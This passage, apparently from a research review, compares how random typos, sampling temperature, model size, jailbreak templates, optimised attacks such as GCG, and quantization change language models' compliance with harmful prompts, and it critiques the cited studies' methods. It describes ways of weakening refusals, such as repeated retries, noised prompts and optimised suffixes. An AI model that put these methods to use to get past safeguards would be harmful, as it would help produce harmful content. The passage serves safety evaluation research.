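| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | 46.7 / 71.6 / 77.3 | 19.1 / −3.4 / −3.5 | 65.8 / 68.2 / 73.8 |
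| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 / 76.7 / 87.3 | 18.6 / −14.0 / −18.8 | 59.9 / 62.7 / 68.5 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 85.6 / 97.1 / 98.0 | 10.7 / −1.3 / −1.6 | 96.3 / 95.8 / 96.4 |

(The paper labels all of Zephyr's sampled results as using a threshold of zero. The figures here come from the rows that stand where the calibrated ones do for every other model.)

The noise effect shrinks in every model once sampling begins, and in five of the eight it turns negative at both temperatures. It shrinks because the baseline rises, by as much as 46 points for Vicuna. Between greedy decoding and temperature 1, compliance under scattered noise rose by 1.7 to 8.9 points in six models and stayed flat in the other two, Llama 3.1 and Zephyr. It didn't fall by as much as a point in any model at either temperature. The totals in the last column therefore don't support Vega and colleagues' conclusion that sampling tends to improve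 safety.

In both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the noise effect drops steeply as the temperature rises, but compliance with noised prompts doesn't fall. Llama 3.1 complied with about 21% of them at every temperature, while Llama 3 went from about 36% to 45%. Someone who read only the noise effects would think that both models had become safer. The thresholds don't create this pattern. When one flagged answer is enough to count as compliance in every setting, Llama 3.1 stays at about 28% and Llama 3 rises from 45.6% to 54.9%.

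Switching from greedy decoding to sampling changes two things at once, because the unchanged prompt gets 25 distinct answers instead of one and the answers also become more random. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changes only the randomness, and it increased compliance in all eight models, by 0.9 to 10.6 points at baseline and by 0.3 to 5.8 points under scattered noise. A higher temperature therefore made these models somewhat less safe when a user makes 25 attempts.

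The sampled results all count the best of 25 tries, so they don't show how temperature affects a single answer. A high temperature could make the average answer less compliant while raising the chance of at least one compliant answer in 25. Something like this happened in Larsen's tests. The overall compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate, the share of prompts whose label changes between repeated runs, rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. When refusals are unstable, a user who keeps retrying is more likely to get a harmful answer, even if the average answer is no more harmful.

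Vega and colleagues describe one attempt per prompt for the sampled baselines in their results caption, but seem to describe 25 in the main text. The higher figure is much more plausible. Vicuna complied with 41.3% of the unchanged prompts under greedy decoding, and it seems unlikely that a single random answer per prompt at temperature 1 could raise that to 87.3%. The totals hold in either case. If the baseline column did show single attempts while the noise effects were measured against 25, the true compliance under noise would be at least as high as the table shows, which would further weaken the case for sampling.

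### Noise against plain resampling

At temperature 1, resampling the unchanged prompt raised compliance above the greedy baseline by 10.9 to 46.0 points. In seven of the eight models, all but Llama 2, this was a larger increase than the most effective kind of noise produced under greedy decoding. The scoring rule favored resampling, however, because unchanged prompts needed only one flagged answer to count as compliance, while most kinds of noise needed two or three. When one flagged answer was enough for both, resampling raised compliance more than the average of scattered noise in four models and less in the other four, sometimes narrowly.

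For random blocks at the start or end of the prompt, the thresholds are already equal. These blocks produced less compliance than plain resampling in all eight models and at both temperatures, by between 1.1 and 24.2 points. They must have lowered the average chance of compliance on at least some prompts, because a lack of variety in the noised prompts can't explain the result. When one success is enough, variety helps if the average chance stays the same. For example, two attempts with a 50% chance each succeed at least once 75% of the time, while attempts with chances of 90% and 10% do so 91% of the time. Gibberish around a harmful request therefore often pushed these models toward refusing, or toward an answer too unhelpful to count.

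The effect of scattered noise is harder to judge because it depends on the threshold for flagged answers. The table shows the published noise effects at temperature 1 for blocks at the end and for deleted characters, which were the most effective kind of noise for most of the models. The last column uses a threshold of one flagged answer instead of two.

| Model | Block at the end (points) | Deleted characters, two flagged answers needed (points) | Deleted characters, one flagged answer needed (points) |
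|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −3.3 | +6.2 | +14.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −11.6 | +4.0 | +13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −17.1 | −8.7 | −1.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −1.8 | −1.1 | +2.7 |
| Phi 3 Small | −10.0 | +6.7 | +19.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | −11.3 | −2.7 | +3.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | −24.2 | −17.3 | −10.2 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | −3.3 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Requiring two flagged answers for deletion but only one for the unchanged prompt biases the comparison toward resampling, because a prompt that draws exactly one compliant answer in 25 counts against the model only when its text is unchanged. Setting every threshold to zero, so that one flagged answer is enough in both cases, removes that bias but brings back the judge's extra false positives on damaged prompts, which biases the comparison toward noise. The truth probably lies somewhere between the last two columns.

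Under both rules, deletion increases compliance in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 Small, and the same holds at temperature 0.7. In Vicuna, it reduces compliance under both rules. For Mistral and Qwen 2, whether deletion increases or reduces compliance depends on the threshold, so the data don't show whether deleting characters had any effect beyond that of asking again.

Even the three positive cases are less certain than they look. The same rough correction for judge errors used on the greedy results leaves a deletion effect of about 3 to 4 points at temperature 0.7. At temperature 1, it leaves about 2 points for Phi 3 Small and roughly none for the two Llama models. This correction may be too large. It assumes that the judge wrongly flags 2.4% of unchanged prompts. If that rate came from greedy runs, where all 25 answers are alike, it would be too low for 25 different sampled answers. The correction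 would then remove too few false positives from the sampled baselines, and the real effect of deletion would be larger than these estimates.

A later test on different models also suggests that typos push refusals both ways. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compared how Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models answered clean prompts and versions with typing errors, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Among 294 pairs with a malicious request, the decision to refuse or comply flipped in 27. Fifteen flips were toward compliance and twelve toward more cautious refusal, a net change of about one percentage point. Each pair had one clean and one damaged prompt, so the damaged version got no extra attempts, and the small net change is in line with the sampled results from 2024.

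The work by Hughes and colleagues suggests the opposite, but they changed the text much more heavily. Noise that heavy may change a model's responses more than resampling can, whereas altering 5% of the characters seems to do so only for some models.

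## Other tests of small and large models

Vega and colleagues compared only ten models, too few to establish a trend with size. Later studies cover many more models and a much wider range of sizes, but their results conflict, and only one used random noise. Most of the others used jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write, or programs search for, to get past a model's refusals.

Models within one family share a developer, but their training often differs. Correlations across families cover more models, but a small model from one company and a large one from another differ in many ways besides size. Trying several attacks on the same models shows whether the effect of size depends on the attack, because each model's training stays fixed. None of these designs varies size alone, which would require training the same model at several sizes on the same text and safety examples.

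### Random tokens and optimised attacks on classifiers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this. The team mainly used the Pythia family, which has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text. Pythia models have no refusal training, so the team turned them into classifiers, which pick one of two labels instead of writing an answer. They trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks: recognising spam, telling whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words. They also trained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the first four tasks.

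Every attack added tokens to the end of the text. The simplest added ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary and, if the classifier still gave the right label, drew ten new ones, up to 1,280 times. Failed attempts did not influence later ones, so this counts as random noise, though with far more attempts than the 25 that Vega and colleagues allowed. The other two attacks optimised the added tokens. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve ten tokens step by step, and BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens, keeping the candidates that work best. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct label to a wrong one, so the success rate is comparable to the share of refusals lost, not to a noise effect in percentage points.

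Larger classifiers were often more robust, but not on every task. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on word length size made no difference. With more attempts, random-token attacks generally gained success less steeply against larger models on five of the tasks, but more steeply on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

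To test refusals, Howe and colleagues ran GCG on the chat versions of Qwen2.5. They used harmful questions from the StrongREJECT test set and counted only those that the model had refused at first. Robustness rose with every step in size. The smallest model had refused 55.6% of the unchanged questions, against 98.1% for the largest, so it was probably tested on the questions that were easiest to refuse, and it still did worst. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from safety training. They tested random tokens only on Pythia classifiers, so their work doesn't show whether larger chat models also refuse more reliably under random noise.

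They then looked at adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the attacked texts to its training data with the correct labels, and train it again. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, but more computation in total because they use more to process each example. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a larger model that started out more robust kept its lead but didn't widen it. Larger models coped better when the attack tokens were placed 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. When the tokens were at the start, the training didn't reliably help any model.

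The team compared offence and defence by estimating how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of any given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so an attacker who also doubles their computation gains an advantage. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers attacked with GCG, though, and random noise may behave differently.

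### Conflicting results from chat models

Tests on chat models give mixed results on how size affects compliance. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between size and average compliance. Larger Llama and Qwen models complied far less in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), but larger Gemma 3 models complied more in *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026). In *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compliance peaked at middle sizes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested only seven models and could not establish a trend. None of these studies used random noise.

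The table gives some results as Spearman correlations (ρ), which compare the order of the models by size with their order by compliance. A value of +1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Compliance as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 59 models, 135 million to 5 billion parameters | Plain requests and 11 kinds of jailbreak | No clear relation on average (ρ = +0.11) |
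| Pal | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B, 72B | Published jailbreak templates | 70.8%, 51.2%, 12.6% |
| Pal | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 70B | Published jailbreak templates | 65.6%, 53.8%, 17.4% |
| Deniz and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Newly generated harmful requests | 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6%, 14.5% |
| Deniz and colleagues | Qwen3.5, five sizes from 4B to 122B | Newly generated harmful requests | Between 0.9% and 1.4% at every size |
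| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma | An attack optimised for each model | Peaks at 14B, 9B and 12B |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Seven models, 3B to 14B | Five kinds of handwritten attack | Unclear (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12) |

The near-zero result from Wang and colleagues is informative for models up to five billion parameters, because a strong overall relation would have been hard to miss with 59 models, but it doesn't cover larger ones. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the −0.64 is compatible with either no relation or a strong one. The individual results also suggest that something other than size matters. Mistral 7B complied with 62.0% of the prompts, while two Llama models with eight billion parameters complied with about 18%, and one billion extra parameters can hardly explain that gap.

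The steep fall that Pal found is less clear than it looks. Pal ran the models with up to seven billion parameters locally at 4-bit precision, used online services for the largest ones, and did not keep the decoding settings the same throughout. Small models also gave many incoherent answers to the templates, up to 31.1% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. As a stress test, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent answer as compliance and subtracted them all. After this adjustment, the rates for the two local Qwen models are nearly equal, at 39.7% and 38.9%, and those for the two local Llama models are close, at 40.9% and 36.4%. The rates for the online models are still far lower, at 11.2% and 15.3%.

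So the only large drop that remains under this harsh test is between the local and online models. Rounding to 4 bits probably can't explain the whole drop, since rounding raised average compliance under noise by at most 10.5 points in Vega and colleagues' tests. But the online services may have added their own filters, and the larger Llama model also comes from a different generation. Pal notes that HarmBench, an earlier benchmark, showed no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

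The evidence that safe rates rise with model size within Gemma 3 has problems too. *SSP-Bench* reports a safe rate of 85.5% for the 27B model in its main results but 13.5% in a table comparing two judges. That table omits the smaller Gemma 3 models, so it can't confirm the trend. The percentages for individual types of harm also imply that the Gemma 3 models answered a different set of prompts from the other models, so comparing them with Qwen3.5 is risky. On an older set of safety tests, the safe rates of Gemma 3 1B and 27B differed by only 1.1 points.

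The peaks in *JailBound* are based on a few sizes per family. *JailBound* also optimised a separate attack for each model, so a high rate could mean that the search happened to work well on that model, not just that its refusals were weak.

### Comparing shifts in log-odds

In Pal's tests, the jailbreak templates added 59.0 points to the compliance rate of Qwen2.5 0.5B and only 10.8 to that of the 72B model. This suggests that the templates weakened the small model's refusals much more, but the two models also started from different baselines, 11.8% and 1.8%. Log-odds make such comparisons easier. The odds of compliance are the compliance rate *p* divided by the rate of everything else, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

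$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The same shift in log-odds can raise compliance by different amounts, depending on a model's starting rate. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds of compliance by *e*², or about 7.4. A model that complies with 2% of prompts has odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The shift raises those odds to 0.151 and the compliance rate to 0.151/1.151, or about 13%, a gain of 11 percentage points. A model that starts at 10% rises to about 45%, a gain of 35 points.

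Log-odds also fit the earlier example of two competing opening tokens. At temperature 1, the log-odds of compliance are −*d*, where *d* is the lead of the refusing token, so a shift of 2 means the lead shrank by 2. This holds only approximately for a whole set of prompts, because the lead varies between prompts.

On this scale, the templates shifted all twelve of Pal's models by 1.7 to 2.9, with an average of 2.3 for the six smaller models and 2.0 for the six larger ones. This difference almost disappears if the judge misses 10% of real compliance and wrongly flags 1% of other answers, though Pal assumed these error rates rather than measuring them. The larger models were therefore safer mainly because they complied less to begin with. The noise effects that Vega and colleagues found convert to shifts of 0.5 to 1.0. These shifts differed little between model sizes except in Qwen 2, where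 the smallest model shifted most.

### Understanding disguised or damaged requests

Better comprehension could raise or lower compliance. A model that understands a disguised request can recognise it as harmful and refuse, but it can also give a useful answer. A weaker model may lose track of the request and reply with something irrelevant, which the judge doesn't count as compliance.

Wang and colleagues found good evidence that a model can appear safe because it understands poorly. Two MobiLlama models complied with 52.9% and 64.3% of plain harmful requests, but with only 1.4% and 8.6% when the attack led up to the request over a long conversation. If the models had understood the conversations and refused for safety reasons, they would probably have refused more of the plain requests too. A judge also rated how relevant the answers were, and the model families that resisted complex attacks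 best gave the least relevant answers.

The effect of size depended on the attack as well. Compliance rose with size for AutoDAN (ρ = +0.44), which evolves fluent jailbreaks from handwritten ones, and for SimpleAdaptive (ρ = +0.50), which combines an elaborate template with an optimised ending. In the SmolLM2 family, compliance under AutoDAN was 0% at 135 million parameters, 34.3% at 360 million and 61.4% at 1.7 billion. The larger models were no more willing to help with plain requests, where compliance stayed between 44.3% and 52.9%, so a plausible reason for the rise is that they understood the long prompt better.

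The 12B StableLM model complied with 18.6% of plain requests, compared with 75.7% and 61.4% for two 1.6B versions. But under AutoDAN, the 12B model complied more often than the smaller versions, at 85.7% compared with 65.7% and 74.3%. The result for plain requests is weaker evidence about comprehension than the AutoDAN result, because plain requests are easy to understand and the 12B model may have had better safety training.

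Niloy and Rahaman tested prompts made hard to read with respelled words, ciphers and other languages. Compliance was nearly the same for the smallest and largest models, at 60% for Llama 3.2 3B and 62% for Phi 4 14B. But their judge counted partial answers as compliance, and it rated only 7.1% of all answers to such prompts as fully harmful. They had not yet checked its ratings against human labels.

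It is unclear how far these jailbreak results apply to typos. A prompt with 5% of its characters changed is usually much easier to read than a cipher, so even a small model may understand it well enough to answer. A larger model would then be little better at complying, but it might still be better at recognizing harmful words that contain typos. That would make larger models more robust to noise than the jailbreak results suggest. None of the studies tested this by measuring how well models of different sizes understand randomly damaged requests.

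### Different training

Models of the same size can differ as much as small and large ones do. Wang and colleagues tested seven chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, and their average compliance ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%. MiniCPM 2B complied with 18.6% of plain requests, while the same model with one extra stage of training on human preferences complied with 45.7%. Pal found a similar gap between models from different developers. Phi 3.5 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, complied with 25.4% of the prompts in jailbreak templates, less than half the rate of Llama 3.2 3B.

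Training could also explain why Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 behave so differently. On the older tests, Gemma 3 1B answered 84.3% of harmless requests that sound risky, and the 27B model answered 94.6%. The larger model was more willing to answer in general, and it often gave harmful content after opening with a warning, which Deniz and colleagues call "disclaimer-then-compliance". The Qwen3.5 models refused nearly all harmful requests at every size, but they also refused 16% to 21% of the harmless ones. Google may have tuned its larger models more towards helpfulness, but Deniz and colleagues did not examine how the different sizes were trained.

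Results with GCG are stronger evidence that training influences how model size affects robustness. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were more robust to GCG. According to Pal, another study found the opposite in models that DeepSeek had retrained on the outputs of a larger model, where GCG succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. The choice of attack can't explain the reversal because both studies used GCG, although their prompts and judges may have differed. Training isn't the whole explanation, because the effect of size also varied from task to task in the Pythia classifiers, which learned from the same data at every size.

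### Different tests

Wang and Pal both tested several of the same small models with jailbreak templates, and their results are far apart.

| Model | Compliance in Wang and colleagues | Compliance in Pal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.7% | 65.2% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 28.0% | 25.4% |

From the 1B to the 3B version of Llama 3.2, compliance more than doubles in one study and falls by 11.8 points in the other. Both studies tested the same released weights, so differences in how Meta trained the two sizes can't explain the disagreement. The studies used different templates, harmful requests and judges. Wang and colleagues also used greedy decoding, while Pal sampled answers from the Qwen and Llama models at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7 and ran all five models at 4-bit precision. Phi 3.5 Mini, the only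 model on which the studies roughly agree, is also the only one that Pal is known to have run with greedy decoding. That may be a coincidence, since sampling a single answer at a moderate temperature seems unlikely to raise compliance by more than 50 points.

The method of judging answers can by itself change which models look safest. Niloy and Rahaman first counted an answer as a refusal if it was very short or contained a phrase from a list. By this rule, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 40.8% of prompts and Llama 3 8B with 16.8%. When a model judged the answers instead, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. The rule had counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as compliance because they used curly apostrophes and the phrase list had only straight ones.

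## Safety audits of quantized models

A quantized model and its original share the same training, unlike models of different sizes. Researchers have audited many such pairs by giving both versions the same harmful prompts. These audits cover more quantization formats than Vega and colleagues tested, but none of the audits described here added random noise.

### What clean prompts can reveal

An audit on clean prompts measures only baseline compliance, so it can miss an increase in the effect of noise. It would have missed this increase in the 4-bit Llama 3 8B that Vega and colleagues tested.

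Greedy decoding makes this blind spot worse because it always picks the most likely token. This hides any damage that shrinks the refusing token's lead without reversing it. An audit that samples many answers to each prompt can detect such damage, so it comes closer to a noise test.

The overall refusal rate can also stay almost the same while responses to individual prompts change in both directions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded only the cache in which a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, not the weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B refused 61.9% of 520 harmful prompts, compared with 63.1% originally. But 15.2% of the original refusals, or about 50 prompts, had turned into compliance, so about 44 other prompts must have changed from compliance to refusal. Llama 3.1 8B, which originally refused 93.1% of the prompts, lost only 0.8% of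 its refusals. Mistral was probably about equally likely to refuse or comply on many more prompts, and a typo could also change its response to those.

The first broad audits date from 2024. According to the summary by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Hong and colleagues found that quantization generally did less harm than pruning, which deletes weights, and that Llama 2 models kept their fairness scores at 4 bits. Xu and colleagues argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to safety after compression. Later audits examined this argument using more formats and more direct measures of quality.

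### Fewer refusals at the same quality

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether developers can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The study covers 51 versions of six models with one to seven billion parameters: six baselines, 34 GGUF versions at nominal precisions from 8 bits down to 2, and 11 AWQ or GPTQ versions at 4 bits. Each version received 735 prompts to test quality and 468 to test safety. The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text.

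In nine versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality improved or fell by less than two points. The table shows the change in the refusal rate, with the change in BERTScore in brackets.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | GGUF at 2 or 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 (+8.3) | −68.2 (+8.5) | −13.6 (+1.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 (−0.8) | −20.9 (0.0) | – |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 (−1.5) | −12.3 (−0.3) | – |
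| Phi-2 | – | −55.5 (+3.2) | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | −12.3 (+2.4) |

A tenth version, Mistral 7B at 2 bits, just missed the quality limit, and its refusal rate fell 11.4 points. Qwen2.5 1.5B is absent because its AWQ and GPTQ versions lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them. No quality measure tracked safety consistently. Kadadekar tested 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

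GGUF did far less damage at 4 to 8 bits, where no version's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, as scored by a judge model. The largest change was 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Even so, Kadadekar rejected one of the six 4-bit GGUF versions after cross-checking the safety results, and recommends testing each model separately at 4 bits and below.

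These judge-based figures are smaller than the largest losses in the table, probably because the table counts refusals with a list of phrases. The versions that lost most refusals also opened their remaining refusals in more varied ways, and a phrase list can miss a refusal that uses new wording. One of the nine cases seems to depend on whether a phrase list or a judge identifies refusals. The 3-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B lost 13.6 points in the table, but the judge found no change above 8.2 points in any 3-bit version, which is below the study's 10-point limit. That is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's report that relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, left all ten classifications unchanged. The losses of 50 points or more are too large for differences in wording to explain.

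A more serious complication is that Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in two others. The version counts suggest that the baselines came from the GGUF group, and that for two models the baseline was itself an 8-bit version. If so, every AWQ and GPTQ result reflects a change of program as well as a change of precision. Programs can differ in how they mark the user's message and the start of the answer, which can affect refusals. The BERTScore for Llama 3.2 1B also rose by more than eight points, which suggests that something besides rounding changed, since rounding rarely improves answers. The results are a good reason to test the exact model and program that people will use, but they don't establish that AWQ and GPTQ rounding alone removes so many refusals.

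### A screen based on refusal wording

Because the affected versions worded their refusals differently, Kadadekar built a screen from four features of the wording: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, the overall variety of openings, and the average length of a refusal. For each version, the screen measures how far each feature has moved from the baseline, scales the changes to lie between 0 and 1, and adds them up, giving more weight to features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

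The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B used its most common opening less often (down 33.5 points), and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average. It scored 0.43. Versions that score below 0.10 count as low risk. This group includes 23 of the 45 quantized versions and none of the ten problem cases. Every AWQ and GPTQ version scored above 0.10.

The screen caught all ten cases, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because Kadadekar chose the features and the limit on the same 45 versions. The result held when he recalculated the weights with each version left out in turn, but he kept the features and the limit fixed. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 72% even for very similar models. Used alone, the share of unique openings caught nine of the ten.

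The screen also requires a tester to run harmful prompts through both versions, so it saves only the step of having a judge label the answers. Kadadekar's judge labels and the second pass by Claude took only about 15 hours of GPU time and $25. He presents the screen as a way to decide which versions need direct safety tests, not as proof that the others are safe, and advises recalibrating it for other models and judges.

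### Broken output

Agnihotri and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models at different precisions. They gave the larger model, Qwen3-4B, 300 SORRY-Bench prompts at each precision. It complied with 14.7% of them before quantization, 19.0% under INT4, which simply rounds the weights to 4 bits, and 11.0% under AWQ. They ran each test once and gave no margins of error. For rates this size, the margin of error on the difference is roughly five or six points, so chance could explain both changes. In a separate run with 426 prompts and a different judge, INT4 raised compliance from 35.9% to 44.1%, which is better evidence of a real increase. They also showed that a model can refuse some inputs at full precision but answer them after quantization.

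The 4B model could still follow ordinary instructions under INT4, and its success rate on a test of explicit instructions fell by only one point, to 82.3%. Qwen3-1.7B did much worse, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Its compliance on 450 harmful prompts rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, which would normally be alarming.

Many of those answers were repetitive nonsense, however. To find them, the team measured how often each answer repeated sequences of three words:

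$$R = \frac{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{unique}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of three-word sequences in the answer and *N*<sub>unique</sub> is the number of different ones. Answers with *R* above 30% counted as incoherent. These made up 3.1% of answers at full precision, 7.6% under AWQ and 42% under INT4.

Those percentages show that the judge labelled some incoherent answers as compliance. Under INT4, it labelled about 349 of the 450 answers as compliance, but the repetition check flagged 189 as incoherent. Even if all 101 other answers were among those flagged, at least 88 flagged answers must have counted as compliance. The rate of coherent compliance was therefore at most 58.0%, barely above the 56.7% compliance rate at full precision, and would be only 35.6% if the judge had labelled all 189 as compliance. Broken output could account for the whole increase,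 although an answer can also give real help before it starts to repeat itself.

Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma 7B with SmoothQuant, a method that uses 8-bit weights and activations. The quantized model broke down and produced irrelevant or meaningless text. On two safety tests, the automatic judges still recorded 100% compliance, which made the model look maximally dangerous. Its output was equally useless on the English part of a third test, MultiJail, but there the judge could label answers as invalid, and it did so for 99.8% of them.

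Broken output can also be mistaken for refusal, as it probably was when Vega and colleagues tested a 4-bit Qwen 2 7B. Results on MultiJail show why it helps to report invalid answers separately. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ and tested it in Korean, safe answers fell from 15.2% to 6.9%, but unsafe answers also fell, from 26.3% to 20.5%, while invalid answers rose from 58.1% to 72.2%. The model had mostly become worse at answering in Korean, not more willing to help with harmful requests. Gemma 7B did become less safe in Korean under GPTQ, with unsafe answers rising from 40.8% to 46.6%.

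Typos in the prompt and quantization can both make a model's answers less coherent. If a judge has only two labels, the combined effect of typos and quantization on compliance may partly reflect which label the judge gives to incoherent answers.

### Precision and sampling together

Few studies vary both precision and sampling. Al Hakim and colleagues did so with the 300 harmful prompts in the HEx-PHI test set. Each version of a model answered every prompt under 49 decoding settings. Twenty settings varied the temperature from 0.05 to 1, and the others limited which tokens the model could choose. A scoring model picked the worst answer to each prompt, and a second model judged whether it was harmful. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose worst answer was judged harmful.

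| Model | Full precision | FP8 | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | Broken output | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

GPTQ and AWQ use 4-bit weights here, and the other three methods use 8 bits. Apart from the broken Gemma version, no method changed the rate by more than 2.7 points, or eight prompts, which could be chance. If 4-bit rounding had badly weakened many refusals without reversing them, 49 draws would probably have produced more harmful answers. The Llama 3.1 result also fits Vega and colleagues' finding that 4-bit quantization only slightly changed the effect of noise on that model. But a typo changes the scores before sampling begins, so refusals that survive repeated sampling can still fail under noise.

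Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that FP8 and LLM.int8(), which set the scale for activations while the model runs, are more stable than methods that fix their settings in advance. But FP8 and LLM.int8() both use 8 bits, while two of the three fixed methods use 4. SmoothQuant, the only fixed method at 8 bits, was almost as stable except on Gemma, where it failed. The number of bits may therefore explain most of the difference.

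Taking the worst of 49 answers also mixes all the temperatures together. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly about repairing quantized models, reported results for two temperatures separately. 4-bit AWQ raised the compliance of Llama 2 7B from 25.8% to 30.3% at temperature 0.7, and from 29.8% to 37.1% at 0.95. The effect of quantization grew from 4.5 to 7.3 points for Llama, but hardly changed for Gemma 7B, from 5.7 to 5.8 points. This is weak evidence that a higher temperature makes quantization more harmful, because only one of two models showed it.

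There is also reason to doubt that rounding caused the whole increase. With 8-bit AWQ, Gemma's compliance rose by 5.6 and 5.7 points, almost exactly as much as with 4 bits, although 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller. Vega and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no effect at 8 bits. A difference in software or settings between the original and quantized runs would explain Gemma's similar increases at 8 and 4 bits better than lost precision would.

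### Protecting the critical weights

The method that gives the study by Al Hakim and colleagues its title keeps some weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. To choose them, the team estimated how sensitive the model's error on a set of examples is to each weight *θ*, using the average squared gradient *I*. The safety score is

$$S(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

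where *I*<sub>safe</sub> comes from safety examples, *I*<sub>general</sub> comes from ordinary instructions, and *β* sets how much the second term counts. A high score marks a weight that matters more for safety than for general ability. The team added a similar score for fairness and protected the 60% of weights with the highest totals.

In the tests with 49 decoding settings, protection lowered the rate for 4-bit AWQ from 9.0% to 7.3% in Llama 3.1 and from 14.0% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5, but raised it from 8.7% to 9.3% in Gemma. These differences are again small for 300 prompts. The gains in other languages were much larger. Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 31.9% of Arabic prompts at full precision, 24.7% with ordinary AWQ and 89.1% with protection.

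That last figure is puzzling because the full-precision model already has every weight at 16 bits. Protecting weights can prevent damage from rounding, but it can't by itself explain a result so far above the original model's. Rounding the other weights may have happened to suppress harmful answers, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

Protecting weights also gives up much of the memory saved by quantization. With 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, compared with 4 for ordinary AWQ. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. With 20% protected, Llama 3.1 did just as well in the test with varied decoding, at 6.7%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions was 2.7 points lower than at full precision.

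### Why "4-bit" is not one treatment

The effect of 4-bit quantization varies so much between audits that an average would mean little. The table shows changes on harmful prompts without noise.

| Study | Model | 4-bit format | Change in compliance (points) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six models, 1B to 7B | GGUF (Q4_K_M) | Refusals changed by up to 2.7 | Gemma 3 12B |
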